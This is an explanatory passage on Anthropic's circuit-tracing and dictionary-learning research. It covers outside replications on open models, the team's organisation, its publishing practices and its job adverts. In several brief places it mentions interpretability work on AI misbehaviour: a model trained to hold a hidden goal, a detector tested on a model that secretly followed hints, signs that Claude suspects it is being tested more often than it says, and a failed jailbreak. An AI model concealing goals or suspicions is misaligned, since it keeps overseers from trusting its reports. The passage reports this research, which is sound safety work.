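The method's largest gap, which more compute alone can't fix, is that it takes attention patterns as given. It can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found the right word to copy. The team had already explained this in 2021 for two-layer models, where induction heads do the copying. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that in this respect their method could look like a step backward.

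The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer, but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. In a separate manual investigation, the team found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but its account of how they work involved a good deal of conjecture.

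In principle, the approach extends to attention. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a product of their two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features, the product is a sum over pairs of features, and each pair has a weight that shows whether it raises or lowers the attention. But with 100 active features on each token, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens, and several heads may jointly perform one function. The team thought that a dictionary for the attention layers might make the analysis manageable. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025), Olah began to restate the 2021 account of attention in terms of features.

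### Hours per prompt

An experienced researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Experiments to confirm it take longer. In its public announcement, Anthropic put the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. That is quick compared with the thousands of hours that went into the circuits of Inception v1, although the team first had to train the CLT and build the software. The method is still slow for routine use, because modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each token would need its own graph.

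Anthropic expected to need both a better method and help from AI in reading the graphs. In May 2025 it released public tools for making them. Other researchers have looked for ways to handle long texts with less compute. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts from a wrong answer and a correct alternative, and traces the difference between their scores back to the input and the model's internal states. Its graphs can cover long inputs, and they start from the kind of failure a developer would want to explain.

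## The release of circuit-tracing tools and what outsiders checked with them

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers with attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders could read the graphs but couldn't make their own, because the model is closed. On May 29 the company released software that makes such graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski as the developers of the library, called circuit-tracer. Both were in the Anthropic Fellows program, in which outside researchers work on a project with mentors at the company. Their mentors were Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who were first authors on the two March papers. Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, built the online version.

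### What the library does

A user of the circuit-tracer library supplies a model, a set of transcoders for it and a prompt. The library computes the graph, prunes it and opens it in the interface that Anthropic's researchers had used. The user can then group and label features, set some of them to new values, and see how the model's output changes. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the library could handle a model with 14 billion parameters, while the largest in earlier open-source work of this kind had two billion.

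Memory was the main difficulty, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps the decoder weights on disk and loads them only when needed. Gemma 2 2B then fits on a GPU with 15 GB of memory, which Google offers free through Colab.

Long prompts remain a problem because the number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, so the table of possible edges grows with the square of that length. The library therefore lets users cap the number of features, but even at the later default cap of 7,500, the table has about 56 million entries for pairs of features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extended the library to versions of Gemma 3 that can read images, reports that one graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

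The library doesn't train transcoders, so users depend on ready-made ones. At first these existed for Gemma 2 2B, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and for Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and Piotrowski's team later trained sets for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with up to 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B. A 2026 package page for *circuit-tracer* also lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and all sizes of Gemma 3. An outside group released *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for people who want to train their own transcoders.

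### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia lets people examine the insides of models in a web browser. Its developers released the site's code in March 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026). Visitors can type a prompt, get a graph a few seconds later and share it as a link. They can also upload graphs made with other software. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June.

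The site also labels features automatically, which matters when a graph has hundreds of them. The older labeling method relied mostly on the tokens where a feature was most active. For one Gemma feature, this produced the label "citation numbers". Johnny Lin's team at Neuronpedia started also showing the labeling model the tokens that came next. For this feature, those tokens were all the number 8, and the label became "say 8".

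For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the site shows only the graphs from Anthropic's paper. Visitors can click through the nodes but can't enter a new prompt.

### What Anthropic did not release

Anthropic released neither Haiku's weights nor the dictionary of 30 million features behind those graphs. Without them, nobody outside the company can trace a new prompt in Haiku, repeat any of the interventions, or try the prompts that Anthropic left out. Not having the omitted prompts is a serious limitation because the published cases were all successes, while the researchers had found the method satisfying on only about a quarter of their prompts.

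Outsiders can apply the same method to another model, but the result is only indirect evidence about Haiku. If Gemma 2 2B also uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, the account of Haiku becomes somewhat more believable, but a different result would be little evidence against it, because Gemma is a much weaker model and may work differently. Open models are more useful for testing the method itself. If transcoders give a misleading picture of a model that researchers already understand, researchers have reason to distrust them on Haiku too.

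### Dallas and Michael Jordan in Gemma

Hanna and Piotrowski's team repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B with its largest CLT. The graph again contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. The team multiplied these features' activations by −4 and set features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. Gemma's probability for "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

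Neuronpedia later let visitors run similar tests in the browser. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a demonstration in which turning down the Texas features made Gemma answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and turning down the features for capitals made it answer "Texas".

A second experiment used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The Haiku paper had reported that such prompts activate separate features for the idea of basketball and for the language of the answer. Hanna and colleagues found both kinds in Gemma. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal value, Gemma continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The answer switched to English but was still about basketball, as the Haiku paper's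 account predicts, although Jordan never played for the Celtics.

These results reproduce the original findings on a model that anyone can download. But Lindsey and Ameisen were coauthors, the team chose two of the neatest examples from the original paper, and the interventions were as strong as those on Haiku. Goodfire and the nonprofit EleutherAI wrote their own versions of the method, so their results are more independent.

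### A circuit with a known answer

Goodfire picked a task that researchers already had an explanation for. In 2023, Hanna and two coauthors studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that made years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely.

For Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, made a graph for the 1711 sentence and looked at the features with the most influence on the answer. It then varied the starting year to see what each of them did. Some of the features it singled out were:

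| Starting years for which the feature matters | Ending years it favors |
|---|---|
| nearly all | after 12, and especially after 60 |
| 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| 11 only | around 11 |
| below 27 | low ones, even if they are too early |
| odd ones | even ones |

The first feature promotes 62 even when the war began in 90. The last feature was also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggested that it represents opposition in general, though this is a guess based on one feature.

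Goodfire concluded that the results confirmed that CLTs can find interesting structure, because the graph revealed relevant features without the laborious experiments of 2023. It acknowledged that the results were less clean than those of the older study, in which neurons had responded fairly systematically to the starting year. Many of the CLT features either did not respond to the year or worked only in a narrow range. Goodfire had selected the features with a single prompt, and using more prompts might have removed some irrelevant ones.

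The test was a partial success. Someone with only the graph would have found the right part of the model but might have concluded that GPT-2 compares years using many separate special cases. Haiku's addition graph also consisted largely of special cases, and nobody had an earlier study of Haiku to compare it with.

### The review by five organizations

In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. They reported that the new implementations had reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. The mechanisms in small models were often "less 'exciting'" than Haiku's, and work on larger models was still under way. Nobody had yet reproduced two proposed extensions on open models, one of them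 Anthropic's method for tracing attention.

The review's evidence on rhyming shows that a partial match can be hard to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", small models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the actual rhyme. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the models really combine several rough clues or the transcoder had split one rhyme feature into pieces.

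Because the five organizations signed a single text, their disagreements appear in it mainly as conflicting results. The most important conflict concerns addition. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead showed models adding with lookup tables, as they had for Haiku.

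A simplified example shows how both descriptions could fit the same answers. If the ten possible last digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, starting with 0 at 0 degrees, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum, 540 degrees, is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 is. A model that adds by rotating in this way needs no entry for "6 and 9". But training rewards a transcoder for producing the right output from few active features, and one feature for each pair of digits would do that. In the review's words, transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations.

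The lookup tables might therefore be part of Haiku's own computation, or the dictionary might have produced them. A researcher with access to Haiku's activations could look for the circle directly, but outsiders can only look for it in other models.

The reviewers also pointed out that a graph traces a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They noted that error nodes often hid the important circuits, as with Haiku.

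Four of the teams also jointly compared eleven types of transcoder. They scored each type by how much of the influence on the output they could trace back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. CLTs generally scored higher than single-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, which supports Anthropic's choice to use them, but the difference wasn't dramatic. Fine-tuning the transcoders to imitate the whole model's predictions made them match those predictions more closely but slightly lowered the score, from 0.723 to 0.705.

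Storing the activations of one billion tokens from every layer of Llama 1B takes over 130 TB, too much for most outside groups. The teams found that training without shuffling the activations made little difference to the final quality, although it was less stable. The reviewers suspected that large batches provide much of the same benefit as shuffling. If this result holds for larger models, Anthropic's elaborate shuffle may have been less necessary than it seemed.

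Neel Nanda and Lindsey ended the review with a list of open questions. One was whether a language model could guess the causal steps of a task. If so, researchers might often skip the graph and test the guess directly.

### What later outside work added

Several groups then worked on automating the slowest step, labeling and grouping features by hand. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes a method that sorted the features of the Dallas graph into groups similar to the manual ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label features from five example texts per feature and the tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed. In April 2026 Neuronpedia (2026) added a version of circuit tracing from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention, whose omission was the largest gap in the original method.

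Outsiders also tested the released dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and concluded that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". If that is right, the dictionaries add less to the model's neurons than their size suggests. This would fit the argument of Tigges and colleagues, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that researchers can study neurons directly. Only Anthropic can check whether the same is true of Haiku's dictionary.

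### Code and demonstrations beside the papers

In 2026 Anthropic made such releases a regular practice. In May it introduced natural language autoencoders, a method that trains a copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents results for unreleased and commercial Claude models, including signs that Claude more often suspects it is being tested than says so. Anthropic released the training code, autoencoders already trained for several open models, and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, but it did not release an autoencoder for Claude.

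Neuronpedia hosted the readers for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. It allowed each user 120 requests an hour by default, enough for at most 1,920 tokens (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Lin and Chanin warned that the readers can produce false output and asked for reliable tests of them. An outside contributor, Andy Xu, trained a reader for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly good on simple concepts but couldn't use it to reproduce the finding that models plan rhymes in advance. The small model may not plan rhymes, or the small reader may not detect the planning.

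Fellows' projects are often easier to check because the experiments use open models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on a sparse autoencoder that fellows had trained on a Qwen model and a public collection of chats. The autoencoder averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In October Anthropic published an improved version of its Jacobian lens, a tool from July that reads out words a model represents internally but hasn't written. Kola Ayonrinde, a fellow, led the project and included an improvement that outside researchers had posted on the forum LessWrong. The code, the lenses and a demonstration on a Qwen model were public.

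Outsiders also checked the original lens unusually quickly. Anthropic sent a researcher an advance draft and asked for a public review. By the time *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* appeared, the reviewer and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had repeated experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They made their lens with 25 short prompts, where Anthropic had used 1,000, and a coding agent did much of the work fairly well. Even for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, making a rough lens took about an hour on eight GPUs.

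In a new finding, they saw the lens show Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", and soon afterward "song" or "poem", after an ambiguous line such as "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break. Weakening these tokens seemed to make Qwen worse at working out the context, though the reviewer called the finding preliminary.

A commenter on the review tested a public lens on a Qwen model that secretly followed hints. The lens raised no false alarms on the control texts, but as a detector it scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, a smaller advantage than the commenter had required in advance.

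Qwen differs from Claude in a way that affects the argument of Anthropic's paper. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first identify France, or it might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital. In Claude's middle layers, swapping out the intermediate country changed the answer more than swapping out the capital did, which the reviewer took as evidence against the second, simpler explanation. On some of the Qwen prompts, the two swaps worked about equally well, so that explanation is harder to dismiss for Qwen. Outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on Claude.

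## How Anthropic's team grew, divided its work and published

In April 2024 Anthropic wrote that its interpretability team, which built the Sonnet dictionaries, had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023. It guessed that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, which would mean about a third were at Anthropic. A month later Templeton and colleagues gave the team's size as 18.

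### Counting the team

The team's size in other years is partly guesswork. If nobody left between the start of 2023 and April 2024, the team began that period with at most seven people, and any departures would raise that limit. Anthropic expected to keep growing substantially into 2025, and it later described the team as fast-growing in job adverts without giving its size. Its current team page lists 35 publications but no headcount.

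Author lists are a poor guide to the team's size. The 2021 transformer paper by Elhage and colleagues has 25 authors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Sonnet paper has 26, and the two attribution-graph papers of March 2025 have 27 each. These counts barely changed in more than three years, although the team hired ten people in 2023 alone.

The author lists are misleading mainly because they include people from elsewhere in the company. The Sonnet paper had 26 authors and the team had 18 members, so at least eight of the authors must have come from outside the team. Exactly 18 of the 26 also signed the 2025 papers, and those 18 may have been the team. The Sonnet paper's contribution statement is consistent with this. Of the other eight, seven mainly helped to find particular features, most of them related to safety, and one helped with images.

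If the guess is right, and if the nine new names in 2025 were all new hires, the team had about 27 people by then, but either assumption could be wrong. Authors can also leave the team. Callum McDougall co-wrote all three papers, and by December 2025 he had led most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind. The number of authors also varies by source. The citation that Templeton and colleagues suggest for their paper lists only 22 names, and the four missing people had all worked on the safety-related features.

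A headcount also leaves out a lot of help from other Anthropic teams, and a separate institute with 18 researchers could not have done the same project without it. The Pretraining and Finetuning teams had trained Sonnet, the Systems team supported the computing cluster, and the Policy team helped write a two-page summary of the results.

### Managers and research leads

In April 2024 the team had three main subteams, which worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits and averaged fewer than six people each. Tom Henighan led the dictionary learning project, Chris Olah gave research guidance, and Shan Carter managed the whole team. At Stanford, where Joshua Batson presented Lindsey and colleagues' findings on Haiku, the host introduced him as the leader of the circuits effort.

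Anthropic split the leadership of each subteam between two people. In a job advert from about the same time, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, the company explained that a subteam needs engineering, research, project and people leadership, which it believed was too much for one person on a larger team. By default, the manager handled careers, hiring and schedules, while a technical research lead set the direction. Anthropic said other ways of dividing the job had also worked.

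Two leaders is a lot for a group of six, so the arrangement made sense mainly because Anthropic expected the groups to grow. It also let senior researchers keep doing research. Anthropic's later job advert, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, describes the research lead as an "individual contributor", meaning someone who does technical work rather than managing people. Researchers don't have to become managers to earn more, since the advertised base salary goes up to $425,000 for a research manager and $560,000 in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*.

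The manager's role seems to have become more technical over time. In 2024 Anthropic treated a year of technical experience as a bonus. In the later advert, Anthropic asks for a background in machine learning or a related field and a deep understanding of the team's work, and says the manager will help decide the team's direction.

In April 2024 Anthropic started a working group on model architecture that belonged to both its interpretability and pretraining teams. Some standard parts of a transformer make it harder to interpret. One is layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each part of a layer, and which the interpretability team had spent years trying to get rid of. Changing the design of future models might save much of that effort, but any such change needs the agreement of the pretraining team, which trains the models customers use. The interpretability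 team had tried changing the architecture before with SoLU, an alternative to the usual nonlinear function in MLP neurons, but had decided that it was the wrong approach to the problem it was meant to solve.

The team's work with the alignment researchers often meant using data or models they had helped make. For the Sonnet paper, Evan Hubinger and three others who were not authors helped with a dataset of unsafe code. For one of the Haiku case studies, the team used a model that Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had developed to have a hidden goal.

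The fellows program let Anthropic add people without hiring them as staff. Anthropic credited its fellows with leading the release of the circuit-tracing tools, a project that grew directly out of the team's main work but could be done without access to Claude.

### Who did what on the Sonnet paper

The contribution statement in the Sonnet paper runs to many paragraphs and names the people behind individual tools, experiments and diagrams. In summary:

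| Work | What it included | Some of the main contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Scheduling jobs on the cluster, collecting and shuffling activations, splitting the SAE across chips | Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus |
| Training | Scaling laws, standard comparison runs, changes to the loss | Tom Conerly, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Jack Lindsey |
| Analysis | Testing what features respond to, what they do and which concepts are missing | Nick Turner, Hoagy Cunningham, Emmanuel Ameisen, Brian Chen, Jack Lindsey |
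| Visualization | Feature browser, interactive maps, diagrams | Adam Pearce, Brian Chen, Shan Carter |

For the writing, each section of the paper had its own coordinator.

Fourteen of the 26 authors worked on infrastructure, tools or training methods, and 12 on diagrams and interactive displays. Many did both. Lindsey ran scaling-law experiments, built the steering interface, led the steering experiments and made several of the diagrams. Others specialized more. Templeton and Conerly, who were listed first and were the only ones marked as core contributors, worked mostly on the infrastructure and training that made the large runs possible.

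Much of the work they describe is ordinary software management. The team wrote a program to run long chains of jobs that depend on one another, and a web page to track them. Templeton organized a code cleanup that nine colleagues joined. Conerly argued for regularly training a standard set of SAEs, so that the team could compare each new idea with the same baseline and notice if someone had accidentally made things worse.

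The team's rule of thumb was to adopt a change to the shared training method if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it left the loss about the same and made the method simpler. Bricken, for example, had the idea of multiplying the sparsity penalty by the length of each feature's direction. He tried it first on a related problem, Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it helped here too, and the team came to consider it the most important change since the one-layer experiment. Agreeing on changes to a shared method is slower than letting everyone train dictionaries in their own way, but it makes different people's results comparable.

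The contribution statements in the 2025 papers use similar headings, with separate ones for the interactive graph interface and the case studies. Both papers have the same 27 authors in a different order, with Ameisen first on the methods paper and Lindsey first on the one about Haiku. The team had treated developing the method and applying it as one project. None of these statements gives the hours spent on each contribution, so readers can't work out from them how much of the effort went into, say, the diagrams.

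### A bet on big science

In all three adverts, Anthropic says it believes that "the highest-impact AI research will be big science." It says it works as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" and values these over smaller, more specific puzzles. The statement describes the whole company, but the interpretability team followed it closely.

Big science usually means hundreds of researchers sharing a machine, such as a particle accelerator, that none of their universities could afford. Anthropic's group of 18 was smaller, but it also relied on shared equipment. A dictionary with tens of millions of features needs a data pipeline, a cluster and people to keep both running. Once it exists, the same features can be used to study both code errors and sycophancy. If each of the 18 had pursued a separate question with a separate small dictionary, nobody would have found out in 2024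 whether the method worked on Sonnet.

The drawback is that everyone's work then depends on the same assumptions. The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 and the attribution graphs of 2025 all rely on sparse features being good units for describing a model. If they aren't, most of the team's work over several years loses value at once.

Henighan addressed this risk in the April 2024 update with an essay about the once-accepted theory that heat is an invisible fluid called caloric. The theory was false, but it explained many measurements of the time, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out principles of steam engines that still hold. Henighan thought that the superposition hypothesis "may very well be" disproved one day, but that research based on it could still produce lasting results.

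The analogy is a good reason to work on a theory that might be wrong, but a weaker reason to put most of a team on it, because physicists also needed people trying rival theories of heat. Anthropic kept some variety with its attention subteam and its architecture group, though the researchers in both shared the broader aim of taking models apart into understandable pieces. That aim is no longer central. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the past year toward research that could help with safety within 18 months.

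Fellows' projects partly fill the gap that the big-science approach leaves. They are small and specific, and a failure costs the main program little.

### From Distill to Transformer Circuits

The team publishes most of its research on its own website, Transformer Circuits. The idea came from Distill, an online machine learning journal that Olah and Carter had helped to found. Distill published peer-reviewed articles with interactive diagrams, including *Zoom In*, until it went on hiatus in 2021. The team writes on the Transformer Circuits home page that it thinks interpretability benefits a lot from interactive articles, so it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, it made a website instead. The first paper appeared there in December 2021, along with a set of videos.

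Interactive articles suit this research because a feature's name is only an interpretation of thousands of examples, and a printed paper has room for perhaps five, which the authors choose. In the web version of the Sonnet paper, readers can click on a feature's number to see a larger, random sample of the texts that activate it, including weak activations, and judge whether the name fits. Burget's complaint that the features were "leaky" came from the paper's own plots.

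Readers can check only so much this way. The example texts come from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, because the team didn't use its internal training data here. Neither collection contains the conversations used to train Claude as an assistant, so Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may give an unclear picture of features that matter mainly in such conversations. The team picked the example images by hand.

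All this takes time. Twelve people worked on the displays, and two of them also developed a pipeline just to produce the finished page. But the researchers needed many of the same tools to look through millions of features themselves, so only part of this work was done for publication.

### Notes from the lab meeting

The team has posted short updates between its long papers since at least May 2023. Anthropic introduced them as a mixture of developing ideas and minor points that would probably never become papers. It later added a request to the standard introduction that readers treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments "for a few minutes at a lab meeting".

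From March to August 2024, the team posted an update every month except May, when the Sonnet paper came out. The June and July updates covered work that a journal would have taken far longer to publish. In June, the team reported on its investigation of TopK and gated SAEs, the same month OpenAI published its TopK results. In July, the team discussed feature sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds to the concept it is named after.

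The team also used the updates to offer ideas to other researchers. In April 2024 it proposed training dictionaries in which each feature would have to be sparse in both its activations and its effects on the model's output. A brief trial on a one-layer model produced features that seemed about as good as the usual ones. The team didn't expect to return to the idea for some months, so it suggested that others might want to investigate it.

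The same update, published a month before the Sonnet paper, contained a full recipe for training SAEs, with default values for the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. That paper, the team's most prominent that year, describes the training method only briefly and refers readers to the update for details, even though the team asks people to take its updates lightly.

The team's reports on dead features show why the warning is there. In April the team wrote that less than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training, and that it had built dictionaries with several million features "without issues". In May, using the same test, it counted 35% of the features in Sonnet's four-million-feature dictionary as dead. The April figure may well have been right for the smaller models the team had been using, but anyone who had relied on it to plan a large project would have badly underestimated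 the number of dead features.

Colleagues check the updates to some extent. In April 2025, for instance, Anthropic published a note by Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey on a failed jailbreak and named two other team members as its editors. More recent updates can be very short. The October 2026 update had only one item, a summary of the fellows' improved Jacobian lens, with links to a longer post on LessWrong.

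### Review without a journal

The team lost its journal's peer review when Distill stopped, and has only partly replaced it. Templeton and colleagues thanked five people for reviewing the Sonnet paper, including one from Anthropic's communications team. For the March 2025 papers, the team sought reviews much more widely and thanked 35 people, including Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, and six Google DeepMind researchers, among them Neel Nanda.

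Comments from 35 readers, many of them experts at rival companies, may well be more useful than three anonymous peer reviews. But the authors choose those readers and can ignore their objections, and the public doesn't see the comments. A journal's reviewers could have refused to accept the Sonnet paper until the team fixed weaknesses such as its very small comparison of steering methods. When Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review of its global workspace paper in 2026, the public could at least see the objections.

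Even with formal review, no reviewer could have rerun an experiment on a closed model, which was the larger problem. The field was also so small that independent reviewers were scarce.

Some of the team's work has been peer reviewed. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues published their paper on the circuit-tracer library in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. The paper is 11 pages long and its experiments use open models, so it suited the workshop much better than the Sonnet paper would have.

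In May 2026 Templeton and colleagues also posted the Sonnet paper on arXiv, a widely used repository that doesn't peer review papers. This made the paper easier to find and cite, though readers have to follow a link to the web version to use the interactive displays. The arXiv version lists the same 26 authors, keeps the date May 21, 2024, and adds an abstract. The web version opened with the team "pleased to report extracting high-quality features". At the end of the new abstract, the team acknowledges that the set of features is incomplete and that it has no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

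## The mix of engineers and scientists

Many of the people who built the infrastructure for the Sonnet paper also ran experiments. In the summer of 2023, most members of Anthropic's interpretability team had come from other careers, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering. The team's job adverts from 2024 to 2026 describe the skills it was looking for, but they are indirect evidence of who was already there, since a team like this might well advertise for engineers because it has plenty of scientists.

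### Two jobs that used to be nearly one

| Job and date of the advert | Software experience | Research experience | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, April 2024 | "Significant" | An interest in learning more | $280,000–520,000 |
| Research engineer, January 2026 | 5–10 years or more | Some work on empirical AI research | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research engineer, April 2026 | 5–10 years or more | None required | $315,000–560,000 |
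| Infrastructure engineer, August 2026 | "Significant", with secure and scalable systems | None required | $320,000–485,000 |
| Research scientist, January 2026 | Familiarity with Python | A strong record in any field and some interpretability work | $315,000–560,000 |

In 2024 Anthropic expected its research engineers to do research. Their duties included designing experiments and developing methods for reverse engineering models, and the company said it had no boundaries between engineering and research. Its 2026 advert for a research scientist repeats word for word all four duties listed for the engineers and adds only one, creating and analyzing features and circuits.

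By January 2026, the engineer's duties had shifted toward tools and workflows, though Anthropic still wanted engineers to implement and analyze experiments. It rewrote the advert within the next few weeks, and a job board had a copy of the new text by March 7. Anthropic now asks engineers to build and speed up the systems, design tools for researchers and help make the methods dependable enough for safety audits. The duties don't include running their own experiments. The adverts also no longer include the sentence about having no boundaries.

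The scientist's job changed much less, and Anthropic still described it in the same words in May. Scientists must write code as well as design experiments and interpret the results, but the company no longer expects the engineers it hires to be scientists already. It offers both the same salary range, which suggests that it doesn't regard the engineers as support staff.

The specialization dates back to at least September 2024, when Anthropic was advertising for an "ML Infrastructure Engineer, Interpretability". But the role it advertised in August 2026, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, is further from research than any of the earlier ones. The engineer would be an early member of a new group that works on security, privacy, the management of data and computing power, and tools for the researchers, including AI coding agents. Sample projects include a secure environment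 in which researchers can experiment directly on the weights of frontier models, and a system for deciding which of the team's petabytes of data to keep and for how long.

These problems arise when an organization has a lot of data and many people using it. Security is especially awkward for an interpretability team because its researchers can't do their work without deep access to the models. A company would normally protect its most valuable models by letting as few people as possible access the weights. If the secure route is slow, researchers will be tempted to bypass it.

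### What the skills are for

Training a large dictionary requires people who can keep a job running on thousands of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails on average once in five years. With 4,000 chips, one will fail about every 11 hours, and a failure can stop the whole job because the chips have to exchange results at every step. If the job saves its progress once a day, it has roughly a one in nine chance of getting from one save to the next without a failure. If it saves every hour, a failure loses about half an hour of work plus the time to restart. This example shows why Anthropic listed planning for fault tolerance as a sample project in 2024.

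To run a model with edited activations, engineers have to know which of an inference server's optimizations interfere with reading and changing the intermediate values, and which they can keep. This is why Anthropic tells applicants that experience with production language models carries over to interpretability, even if they have never worked in the field.

Profiling means measuring where a program spends its time. If each training step takes 100 milliseconds, with the chips waiting for data for 60 and computing for 40, then doubling the speed of the computation cuts the step to 80 milliseconds. Loading the next batch while the chips are still working on the current one instead cuts it to 60. Anthropic wants engineers who find and fix problems of this size and then move on, rather than "squeezing the last 0.1%". That makes sense for research code, which the team may replace in a few months.

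Anthropic gave data visualization more prominence in its earlier job adverts, where one sample project was an interactive display of attention between tokens. The April 2026 version mentions only "user-facing research tooling". Researchers still need visualization tools because they judge a feature by reading large numbers of examples.

Experiment design is mostly the scientist's responsibility. Bricken and colleagues' check on a model with shuffled weights needed almost the same computation as their main experiment, and the skill was in thinking to run it. Anthropic asks for scientists who are comfortable with messy experiments and like writing up their results even when they find nothing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved to a more pragmatic approach, which relies on proxy tasks that researchers can test empirically.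 A badly chosen task would lead the whole team to work on the wrong problem.

### Why engineering became a bottleneck

In its 2024 job advert, Anthropic called superposition mainly an engineering challenge, so engineering was supposed to solve a scientific problem. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that engineering and infrastructure had become "a bottleneck" as the research matured, just after telling applicants that the team now worked on safety audits with real deadlines. The team had methods it wanted to use on new models quickly and without mistakes, and research code is often too slow and unreliable for that.

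Staff accounts support this claim, which any employer might make when advertising for engineers. According to Strad's notes on a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, they considered the mathematics of SAEs fairly simple and thought it scaled well to larger models, but the difficulty was in spreading the work over many machines. Goodfire, which does the same kind of work on other companies' open models, describes research and infrastructure as two pillars of interpretability and recruits for both.

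A team with too few engineers can run fewer experiments. Goodfire's overnight run on Kimi K2 would have taken nearly a week with simpler software, so a researcher who needed five such runs, each depending on the one before, would have waited more than a month instead of a working week. When experiments take that long, people stop trying ideas that will probably fail, including some that would have worked. Delays harm an audit more directly, because results that arrive after the model's release can't affect the decision to release it.

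A team with too few scientists can produce many results that mean less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues tested some of OpenAI's best-scoring automated explanations of GPT-2's neurons on new sentences and found that they had this weakness. More GPUs wouldn't have exposed it. OpenAI's team did have good scientists and discussed many of the method's limits itself, so this can easily happen even to a team with the right people.

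The simplest protection is for the same people to do both the engineering and the science, as Leo Gao did for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary and Senthooran Rajamanoharan did for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Few people can do both at that level, so a much larger team will probably have to divide the work. In a 2024 advert for managers, Anthropic said that all its teams needed "a blend of engineering and research expertise", which is easier to find across a team than in each person.

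### Coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are changing what engineers and scientists do. By October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anthropic said that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code.

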